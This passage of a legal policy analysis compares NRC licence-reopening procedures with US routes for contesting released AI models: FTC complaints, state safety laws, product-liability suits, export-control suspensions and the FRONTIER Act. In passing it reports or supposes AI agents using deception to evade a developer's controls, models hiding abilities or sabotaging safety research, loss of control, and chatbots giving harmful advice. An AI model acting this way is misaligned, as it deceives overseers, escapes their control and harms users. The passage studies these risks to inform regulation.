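A person with new information has stronger rights if the NRC is already holding a hearing on the plant, for example on a licence renewal. Under 10 CFR 2.309(c), the judges can admit a late objection for good cause. The person must show that the information was not available earlier, that it differs materially from what was available, and that they filed promptly. The judges have often treated filing within 30 days as prompt. If a new study doubled the expected strength of an earthquake near the plant, a neighbour who filed within a month would probably show good cause. A newspaper summary of a ten-year-old study would not qualify,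 because the information was already available.

The standard rises once the judges have closed the record, meaning they have stopped taking evidence. Under 10 CFR 2.326, a motion to reopen the record must be timely, address a significant safety or environmental issue, and show that the new evidence would probably lead to a materially different result. The judges can excuse lateness if the issue is exceptionally grave. If the objection is new to the case, the person must also show good cause under section 2.309(c). All of this requires sworn statements from people with relevant knowledge, so an opponent has to prove much of the case before getting a hearing on it.

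Massachusetts failed this test after the Fukushima accident of March 2011. The NRC was considering whether to renew the licence of Pilgrim, a reactor on the Massachusetts coast, for another 20 years. In June 2011 the state asked the NRC to reopen the record. Its expert argued that, counting the reactors that melted down at Fukushima, severe accidents had been about ten times as frequent as the plant's analysis assumed. The NRC refused, saying the state had not tied this worldwide count to conditions at Pilgrim or shown that it would probably change the outcome. It renewed the licence in May 2012, and in *Massachusetts v. NRC* (2013) the federal appeals court in Boston upheld the refusal. Unlike Riverkeeper, the state got a court to consider its arguments, though the judges deferred heavily to the NRC on the technical questions.

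The hearing rule of November 2026 may make the stricter test apply sooner. The NRC now sets a "Standard Hearing Completion Date" for each type of case, and anyone who raises a new issue after that date must meet the standards for reopening the record, according to National Law Review. In its March proposal, which used a different name for the date, the NRC said the date would normally be the day on which judges should decide the first round of objections. The schedule would leave room for a second round based on new information, but only critical issues should be admitted after the date. The NRC worried that opponents could otherwise delay a licence simply by filing another objection near the end.

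The proposal let people raise late discoveries that came before the scheduled date or were serious enough to meet the higher standard. Once the NRC has issued the licence and the proceeding has ended, there is no hearing to join, so a person with new information has to file a petition under section 2.206. Someone who never became a party to the hearing usually cannot challenge the licence in court either, as the Supreme Court held in *NRC v. Texas* (2025).

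### Orders that neighbours cannot make stricter

The NRC can also change a licence without waiting for a petition. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. To issue an order under 10 CFR 2.202, the NRC must allege a violation, a potential hazard or other facts that justify the action. The plant's owner then has 20 days to answer and demand a hearing, unless the order sets another period. If public health or safety requires it, the NRC can make the order effective at once and hold any hearing afterwards.

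The order must also tell other people who may be adversely affected, such as neighbours, how to request a hearing, but *Bellotti v. NRC* (1983) makes this a narrow opportunity. In January 1982 the NRC fined the owner of Pilgrim $550,000 for safety violations and ordered it to draw up a plan for better management. Francis Bellotti, the attorney general of Massachusetts, wanted a hearing on whether the plan went far enough and whether the reactor should keep running in the meantime. The NRC replied that the only issue was whether to uphold its order.

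The federal appeals court in Washington agreed with the NRC. The Atomic Energy Act gives a right to a hearing to anyone whose interest a proceeding may affect, but the NRC can decide what the proceeding is about. Bellotti wanted further improvements but did not claim that the order would make Pilgrim more dangerous, and striking it down would not have made residents safer. The court also feared that owners would stop consenting to safety orders if each one could lead to a wide-ranging hearing about their plants. It noted that Bellotti could still file a petition under section 2.206. One judge dissented. The weakness of the ruling is that the NRC can shrink the right to a hearing by drafting its orders narrowly, and a section 2.206 petition carries no right to a hearing.

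The rule still applies. In March 2012, a year after Fukushima, the NRC ordered the owners of 31 reactors similar in design to Fukushima's to install more reliable vents, which relieve pressure in the containment building during an accident. Pilgrim Watch, a local group, asked for a hearing because it wanted the vents to have filters that would trap radioactive material. A licensing board refused the request in July, relying on *Bellotti*. Pilgrim Watch would have had a better chance of a hearing if it had argued that the new vents would make an accident worse than it would be without the order.

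### The backfit rule

Even if NRC staff agree with a petitioner, they may be unable to impose what the petitioner wants. The backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, covers changes to a plant's equipment, design or procedures that result from a new or altered NRC requirement. The version the NRC issued in 1988 requires an analysis showing that such a change, called a backfit, would substantially increase public protection and that the increase justifies the cost.

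The NRC can skip this comparison if the plant is violating an existing requirement, or if the change is necessary for adequate protection, the minimum level of safety that the Atomic Energy Act requires. The NRC cannot lower that minimum because of cost. In 1987 the appeals court in Washington struck down an earlier version of the rule because it seemed to let the NRC consider cost when deciding what adequate protection required. Two years later the court upheld the new version.

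The rule helps explain why Galatis did better than Riverkeeper. He alleged a violation, and the NRC can enforce existing terms without a cost comparison. Someone who wants a compliant plant made safer has to convince the NRC that the plant falls below the minimum or that the improvement is worth the money. The filters that Pilgrim Watch wanted ran into this difficulty. In November 2012 NRC staff recommended filtered vents, although their calculations alone did not show that the benefits exceeded the costs. In 2013 the commissioners ordered stronger vents but not the filters, and in 2015 they dropped the idea of a filtering rule.

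The commissioners can set the rule aside if they consider a change important enough, but outsiders cannot make them do so. In March 2012, the commissioners exempted from it an order for better water-level gauges in spent-fuel pools.

Plant owners had asked for limits on new demands because the NRC sharply tightened its supervision after Three Mile Island. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1981 survey in which operators complained that frequent new orders and reporting duties distracted them from running their plants safely. A consultants' study that utilities commissioned in 1994 found that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. These complaints come from the regulated industry, but the problem is real, because an owner who has to redesign the same system every few years may make mistakes as well as spend more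 money.

### No deadline, but no right to a hearing

The petition under section 2.206 addresses one of the main difficulties with harm that appears late. A petitioner can file at any time while a licence exists and can rely on anything learned since the NRC granted it. The NRC can respond by reopening the licence, and can even revoke it, but the petitioner depends almost entirely on the NRC's willingness to act. An AI agency with the same procedure would have to accept a petition about a model a year after its release, but it could refuse to restrict the model without holding a hearing or, in most cases, having a court review its refusal.

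The NRC's case for this arrangement rests on its knowledge of the whole industry. It has resident inspectors at operating plants and can compare a petitioner's concern with hundreds of others. If every petition led to a hearing, opponents could challenge the same licence repeatedly, and the NRC's engineers would spend their time on whichever plant had the most determined critics. The petition still gives the public a formal way to present evidence and receive a reasoned answer. In *Just Nuclear*, Righetti, Lewis and colleagues judge the wider system fairly favourably because they find many opportunities for public participation in how federal and state authorities license nuclear plants and choose their sites. But that finding concerns decisions made before a plant runs, when the public's rights are strongest.

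The staff time that petitions take is a weak argument against reviewing them more thoroughly. Some staff told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that they had spent more than 150 hours on a single petition. But even if each of the 38 petitions had taken 500 hours of staff time in total, the NRC would have needed fewer than three full-time employees to handle them over those four years. Full hearings would take far more staff time, so this is a stronger argument against a right to a hearing.

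Critics object most to who decides the petitions. Some petitioners told the auditors that the NRC has a conflict of interest, because the staff who made a decision also judge petitions that challenge it. NRC staff answer that section 2.206 is a way to request enforcement and was never meant as an appeal. This describes the rule correctly, but it does not help a plant's neighbour who has no other way to appeal. If new evidence suggests that the staff were wrong to consider the plant safe, the neighbour has to persuade the same office to admit its mistake.

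The NRC has at times been too lenient. In 1997 the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised it for failing to make owners correct safety deficiencies and for tolerating declining performance at some plants, as Longstreth and colleagues recount. Officials would be least inclined to grant an outsider's petition in such a period, when it would be most valuable. Courts could correct this only in extreme cases, since *Chaney* protects a mistaken refusal almost as well as a sound one.

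Delay is a further problem because the plant can keep running while the NRC considers a petition, unless the NRC decides that the danger calls for immediate action. In July 2025, the NRC's *2.206 Petition Documents* page still listed a petition on Diablo Canyon as under consideration. One of the petitioners was San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, which had won the 1986 case over the plant's fuel racks.

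## Complaints and lawsuits against a released model in the United States

The United States does not license frontier models, so there is no licence to reopen after one causes harm. A person harmed by a model can instead complain that the developer misled consumers or broke a published safety promise, or sue over the injury.

### Asking the Federal Trade Commission to halt a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair or deceptive business practices and takes complaints from anyone at any time. The person who complains does not become a party to any investigation or case that follows, and the FTC usually does not disclose an investigation until it acts.

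On 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit research group in Washington, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company and "enjoin further commercial releases of GPT-4". CAIDP's *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023) draws heavily on OpenAI's own safety documents. OpenAI had written that GPT-4 could reproduce demeaning stereotypes and that its safeguards were "limited and remain brittle". CAIDP argued that the company had therefore released the model with full knowledge of the risks, and without any independent assessment.

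This evidence also weakened the complaint, because a company that discloses a risk is harder to accuse of deception about it. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. The complaint came two weeks after the launch, when hardly anyone could have documented an injury. CAIDP cited international principles on AI as "established public policies", but the Act lets the FTC treat public policy only as supporting evidence, not as the main basis for a finding.

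Even if CAIDP had persuaded the FTC, the agency could have stopped GPT-4 only by getting an injunction from a federal court, winning an administrative case against OpenAI, or getting the company to accept an order. The FTC has used settlements to make companies give up AI systems. In 2021, one settlement required the photo-app company Everalbum to delete algorithms it had developed with its users' photos. In July 2023, *The Washington Post* reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a long demand for records, partly about false statements OpenAI's products made about people, but the FTC did not publicly attribute the demand to CAIDP's complaint. No public finding or order on GPT-4 followed, and OpenAI kept selling it.

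The FTC is now conducting a wider investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It opened the investigation in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. About two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also intends to question executives under oath.

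The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should pay for any harm when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone. That rule would apply to testing, whereas the FTC's questions about marketing and safeguards bear more directly on models already on sale. But as of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation or what it might do about one, according to Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

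### What developers must publish and report under state law

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives complainants a firmer basis for a complaint. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish, and comply with, a safety framework that sets out how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report on each new model, including a summary of their risk assessments and the results. The report can be published as late as the day of release, so outsiders may have no time to object beforehand, whereas 30 days of comment are usual for a change to a reactor's licence.

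The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An attorney general could have used that rule to argue that a release was itself unlawful. Amendments in 2026 removed the rule, and the act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now closely follows California's law.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
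|---|---|---|
| By the time of release | Safety framework and report on the model | Safety framework and report on the model |
| After a critical safety incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who enforces the duties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
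| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Can a private person sue for a breach? | No, apart from employees who suffer retaliation for reporting risks | No |

Illinois's SB 315 belongs to the same group of laws. Someone there who wants compensation would probably still rely on an ordinary injury claim.

Most of the harm in today's lawsuits falls outside the definition of a critical safety incident in California's SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If a chatbot gives one teenager fatal advice, the developer probably has nothing to report, unless the death resulted from a loss of control over the model. The attack on Hugging Face, which killed nobody, would most plausibly count if the agents had used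 deception to get around OpenAI's controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but they have no right to make the state respond. They also may not be able to see what a developer has reported, because the law exempts these reports from public-records requests.

A private claimant might try to avoid the ban on private suits by suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a person who has lost money or property sue over a business practice that another statute makes unlawful. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can recover the law's penalties, but it is unclear whether a private claimant could still seek an injunction. Congress may also override parts of these state laws.

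### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), it was the company's most capable coding agent to date. It was also the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity, the level below "Critical" in its Preparedness Framework.

Within days, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the release broke SB 53. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for a model with High cyber capability, to stop it from deceiving its developer, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Since SB 53 obliges a developer to comply with its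 own framework, the omission would be illegal even if the model never hurt anyone.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, which it said required the extra safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Based on its tests and the judgment of its internal Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. But it also called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

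The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have settled the wording before the release. It also doubted the finding on autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

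The Midas Project is right about the timing. A safety rule hardly constrains a release if the developer can wait until the day of release to explain what the rule means. OpenAI's reading could still be correct, but a court would have to interpret the document to decide. If the court rejected that reading, good faith might not protect the company, because SB 53's exception for reasonable, good-faith conduct covers misleading statements but does not mention failures to follow the framework.

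As far as public records show, no court has had the chance to rule on the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty or settlement over the model had become public by early December. The Midas Project could not take the matter to court itself. In September it made a similar complaint about the Astra release, saying that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

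Even if the state had won, it could have collected at most $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, and SB 53 does not provide for withdrawing a model. OpenAI could then have rewritten its framework to require less, provided it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, said the law sets a very low floor, since a developer chooses its own safety plan and only has to describe it honestly and follow it. This makes violations harder to find when a developer promises little.

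### Lawsuits by injured users and their families

Sam Nelson, 19, died in May 2025 after taking Xanax, alcohol and kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. His parents sued OpenAI a year later. They say ChatGPT at first refused to advise him on drugs but, after OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, discussed doses and combinations as confidently as a doctor would. According to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026), the parents accuse OpenAI of skipping necessary tests and rushing GPT-4o's release to keep up with Google and other competitors.

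The lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, comes close to challenging the decision to release GPT-4o, because they can compare a version that refused with a later one that, they say, did not. American law offers them two main ways to argue their case. In a negligence claim, they have to show that a reasonably careful company would have tested GPT-4o further or held it back, and that doing so would have prevented their son's death. In a strict product-liability claim, they can win without proving carelessness if the product had a defect that caused the death. They argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Claimants also say that OpenAI failed to warn users.

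In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped twelve product liability suits over ChatGPT as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), so that one judge can manage them. Five of the first eight concern deaths, and two of the dead were under 18, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents claimants, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

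Some claimants want OpenAI to change its product as well as pay damages. Families who sued in November 2025 want ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm and alert an emergency contact when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Nelson's parents have asked the court to pause the rollout of ChatGPT Health, which lets users upload their medical records. OpenAI says the version of ChatGPT their son used is no longer available, so they had little reason to ask the court to withdraw it.

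### Suits by state attorneys general

States ask for much broader orders. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In September, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and third-party approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida (WLRN, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). If a judge agreed, OpenAI would need something like a licence for its next model, although no legislature has created such a requirement. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), and no ruling on the injunction appears to have followed.

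On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on their residents. They allege that OpenAI misled users about the chatbot's safety and created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health or safety. They want changes to how ChatGPT works, penalties and damages, and a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values (Report, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*, 2026). Texas filed its own consumer-protection suit on 23 October (Brewer, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, 2026). At least ten states are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, besides California's suit over the Hugging Face attack.

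California's case shows that a state can move quickly. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the attack. The suit relies on public nuisance and the state's law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Both grounds are much older than SB 53, and neither depends on what a developer wrote in its safety framework.

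A state can sue without relying on a resident to spend years in court, and it can seek an order that protects everyone in its territory. But residents cannot make their attorney general sue or keep a case going. Democrats won the attorney general's office in Iowa, Kansas and Texas, among other states, in the November elections, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. All three states are suing OpenAI, and their new attorneys general will be able to continue, settle or drop the cases.

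### What the courts have decided

The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued a smaller company, the maker of a chatbot app, over her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her claims of defective design and inadequate warning go ahead.

Lawyers differ on whether the judge ruled that the app was a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court determined that the chatbot was a product, whereas Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The passage quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains the difference by showing that the judge treated the app as a product for claims arising from defects in the app itself, but not for claims arising from the ideas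 or expressions in it. She was deciding only whether the case could proceed, and the parties settled before any court ruled on the merits.

In the San Francisco cases, OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service", and it could still win on this point. Product-liability law generally does not cover services. Courts must also decide how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, and whether section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online platforms from liability for what others post, also protects a company from liability for text its own model generated. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage of the case.

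Other rulings have been procedural. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled that a state court suit by his mother's estate was not sufficient reason to dismiss his own estate's federal suit, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. On 25 November OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that established law does not recognise such claims (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). As of late 2026, no trial appears to have ended with a developer being found liable for releasing a chatbot.

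### Why a verdict is not a review of the release

If Nelson's parents win, the jury will have found that a defect in GPT-4o, or OpenAI's carelessness, caused one death. That verdict would not settle whether OpenAI should have released the model at all, which would require weighing this death and others against whatever good the model did for millions of people.

California's product-liability law allows juries to weigh a design's risks against its benefits, usually by comparing it with a safer design that the company could have chosen. In these cases, the safer design might be the same chatbot with a rule that it end conversations about suicide. A claimant could therefore prove that OpenAI should have added this rule without proving that it should have kept the model off the market.

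The verdict would bind OpenAI only in its dispute with the Nelsons. Another jury could find for the company in a case about the same model and a different death. OpenAI could also pay the damages and keep selling the model unchanged, unless the judge ordered otherwise. Most civil suits settle first, as *Garcia* did, so no court decides whether the company was liable.

Even in the states' suits, courts would not review the release itself. If a court finds that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, the company may be able to comply by correcting its claims. Florida's motion would restrict releases the most, but it concerns future models and would leave decisions about releasing them to a third party.

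A lawsuit nonetheless has one clear advantage over a petition to the NRC, because claimants can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. They may therefore learn what the developer knew when it released the model.

### Leaving the problem to liability

Supporters of liability think it can deal with harm from released models better than an agency that re-examines releases. An agency has to decide in advance which dangers matter and how much testing is enough. Under liability law, a developer that expects to pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to look for dangers itself, and it knows the model best. A court can also deal with harm that nobody predicted, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's test for immediate changes depends on a list of known accidents.

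A developer can be negligent even if its precautions match those of the rest of the industry. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case in which a court held that tugboats without working radio receivers fell short of reasonable care, although most tugs at the time had none. By the same reasoning, a court could find the whole AI industry's testing inadequate. They also argue that voluntary standards, such as the federal government's AI Risk Management Framework, already carry legal weight because judges can use them to decide what care is reasonable. Their evidence comes from nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, and no verdict in an AI case has yet confirmed their view.

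Liability works less well when the harm is spread thinly. If a model's bad tax advice cost two million users $40 each, the total would be $80 million, but nobody would hire a lawyer to recover $40. A class action can combine the claims, unless the contract rules it out or the users' cases differ too much. Some harms may not support a claim at all. In December 2025, according to Mondaq, a federal court in New York dismissed claims that a betting company had designed its product to be addictive, holding that the state's product-liability law requires physical injury. A model that slowly makes many people more dependent or worse informed could be hard to sue over for the same reason.

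The opposite problem arises when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. Suppose a release has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, and a $100 million safeguard would remove that risk. The expected damage is $500 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. But a developer with only $500 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $50 million and it saves money by leaving the safeguard out. Insurance would change this only if the insurer covered the full amount and charged for the risk.

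Congress addressed this problem for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which arranges compensation for accident victims and caps what the industry has to pay. As Kierans and colleagues point out, the cap does not limit the damage an accident could cause. The United States therefore never relied on liability alone to keep reactors safe, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant before anyone is hurt. According to Lau and colleagues, the November roadmap from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, calls for a similar combination for AI, with both liability rules and government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

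## US government orders to withdraw a released model

A lawsuit usually leaves a model on sale while the case lasts, but the US government can act much faster. In June 2026 it used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two released models within a day, without a hearing. Bills now before Congress would create powers specifically for ordering withdrawals. They would give developers more ways to contest an order than Anthropic had, but none is known to give people harmed by a model a right to demand an order.

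### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American customers.

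The evidence came from another American company, which told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' cybersecurity functions, according to press reports that Mayer Brown summarises. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Both sides could have been right, since a weakness can be common and still dangerous. But if competitors' models had the same flaw, suspending only Anthropic's would have done little to stop an attacker, who could have switched to a competitor's.

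Outsiders could not judge this, because the government did not publish the letter or its reasons when it acted. Just Security urged the Commerce Department to explain publicly what threat it saw and what steps would remove that threat.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter exempted no one from the requirement for Fable 5. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

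The suspension ended without any known hearing or judgment. Mayer Brown describes the government's approach as a combination of directives and negotiations, and the 26 June exemption seems to have come from those negotiations. A hospital that still considered Fable 5 dangerous on 1 July would have had no hearing at which to object and no published findings to dispute.

### How an "is informed" letter works

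US export controls restrict the goods, software and technical information that may leave the country. The Commerce Department normally publishes rules stating which items need a licence and for which destinations. To move faster, its Bureau of Industry and Security can send one company a private letter, known as an "is informed" letter, requiring it to get a licence for a particular item or customer. According to Just Security, the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and public rules often follow.

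Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

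Mayer Brown doubts that these provisions cover everything the letter did. The department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had told companies in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving someone remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A lawyer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer but no copy of the model. The second provision also concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner.

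Mayer Brown also cites as support the Remote Access Security Act, a pending bill that would give the department explicit power over remote access. The bill is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions, because Congress sometimes confirms a power that an agency already has. The firm accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave the department some factual basis for its concern about foreign intelligence services.

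An export-control letter would be much less useful against an open-weight model, because the regulations generally exempt software and technology that a company has already published without restrictions.

### Why a court could do little about the letter

The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including that statute's provisions on judicial review. The Commerce Department therefore did not have to invite comments or hold a hearing, and nobody could challenge its decision in court on the usual grounds that it was arbitrary or ignored the evidence.

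A court can still hear a claim that an order violates the Constitution or that the agency acted outside its powers. The Supreme Court made the second claim very hard to win in *NRC v. Texas*, which requires the challenger to show that the agency acted entirely beyond its powers and contrary to a specific prohibition in a statute.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued nonetheless. It asked a federal court to cancel the letter, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its statutory authority. The company had a good argument for standing, because losing access to a product is a concrete injury. Its argument on the law was harder to make, because the advisory opinions suggest that the department had changed its position on remote access, but not that Congress had forbidden the change.

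The end of the suspension made the case harder still, because courts normally dismiss a suit once there is no order left to cancel. They make an exception for orders that are too brief to litigate and likely to recur. The suspension was brief, at 18 days, but Legion LegalTech would also have to show a reasonable prospect of losing access in the same way again.

### Temporary orders under the FRONTIER Act

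The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July with four other members. Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

Like California's SB 53, the bill sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the incident must involve particular conduct by the model, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Both measures therefore leave out most of the harm in today's lawsuits.

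The secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the secretary would have to notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem and respond, unless the secretary explains in writing why the danger leaves no time for this. The order would take effect as soon as the developer receives it, and would have to describe the source of the risk and the conditions for lifting the restrictions.

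The developer then has 10 days to apply for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the application to decide. The secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it, a standard the bill does not define. The secretary may appoint the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order would also review it.

A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restrictions in force, the secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding based on the facts. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding.

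If Lutnick had used this procedure against Anthropic on 12 June, the company could have applied for a hearing until 22 June. An application made on that last day would have required a decision by 22 July. The provisional order would have lapsed on 27 July, and a final order issued just before then could have lasted until late October. Anthropic would have known from the start what it had to do to get its models back. But it might never have received a ruling, because the secretary would have had 30 days to decide and the actual suspension ended after 18 days.

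Except for constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. A developer could therefore lose the use of a model for up to 45 days before a judge could assess the evidence. If the secretary withdrew the provisional order or let it lapse without issuing a final one, the wording seems to rule out ordinary court review altogether. A suspension as short as the one in June could therefore escape review. However, the secretary could not issue a second provisional order of the same kind unless the facts were materially different.

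The federal district court in Washington, D.C., can set aside a final order if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

It is uncertain whether the facts of June would have met the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's point about its competitors might not have helped much, because the definition excludes risks from publicly accessible information only if that information is available from a source "other than a foundation model", the general type of AI model at issue here. The secretary would still have had to show a foreseeable risk of a very large disaster, which is more than the export rules require.

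Obernolte and Trahan also tried to prevent officials from bypassing the procedure. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue to block any other attempt. But a commerce secretary could justify a new export-control letter on other grounds, such as access by Chinese military intelligence. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

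An order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. Someone running a downloaded copy of an open-weight model independently of the developer and its affiliates would apparently be free to continue.

### Incident reports and independent verifiers

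The commerce secretary would need a way to learn of harm that appears after a release. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must report a critical safety incident to a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Such incidents include theft of a model's parameters, loss of control over a model, and actual harm from a catastrophic risk. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert law enforcement within 24 hours.

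Members of the public could also report incidents, confidentially and without a deadline. Under the bill, the under secretary "shall" review every report from a developer but "may" review one from the public. A hospital could therefore submit detailed evidence that a model had escaped its developer's control and never hear back. By contrast, someone who petitions the NRC about a reactor under section 2.206 gets a decision with reasons.

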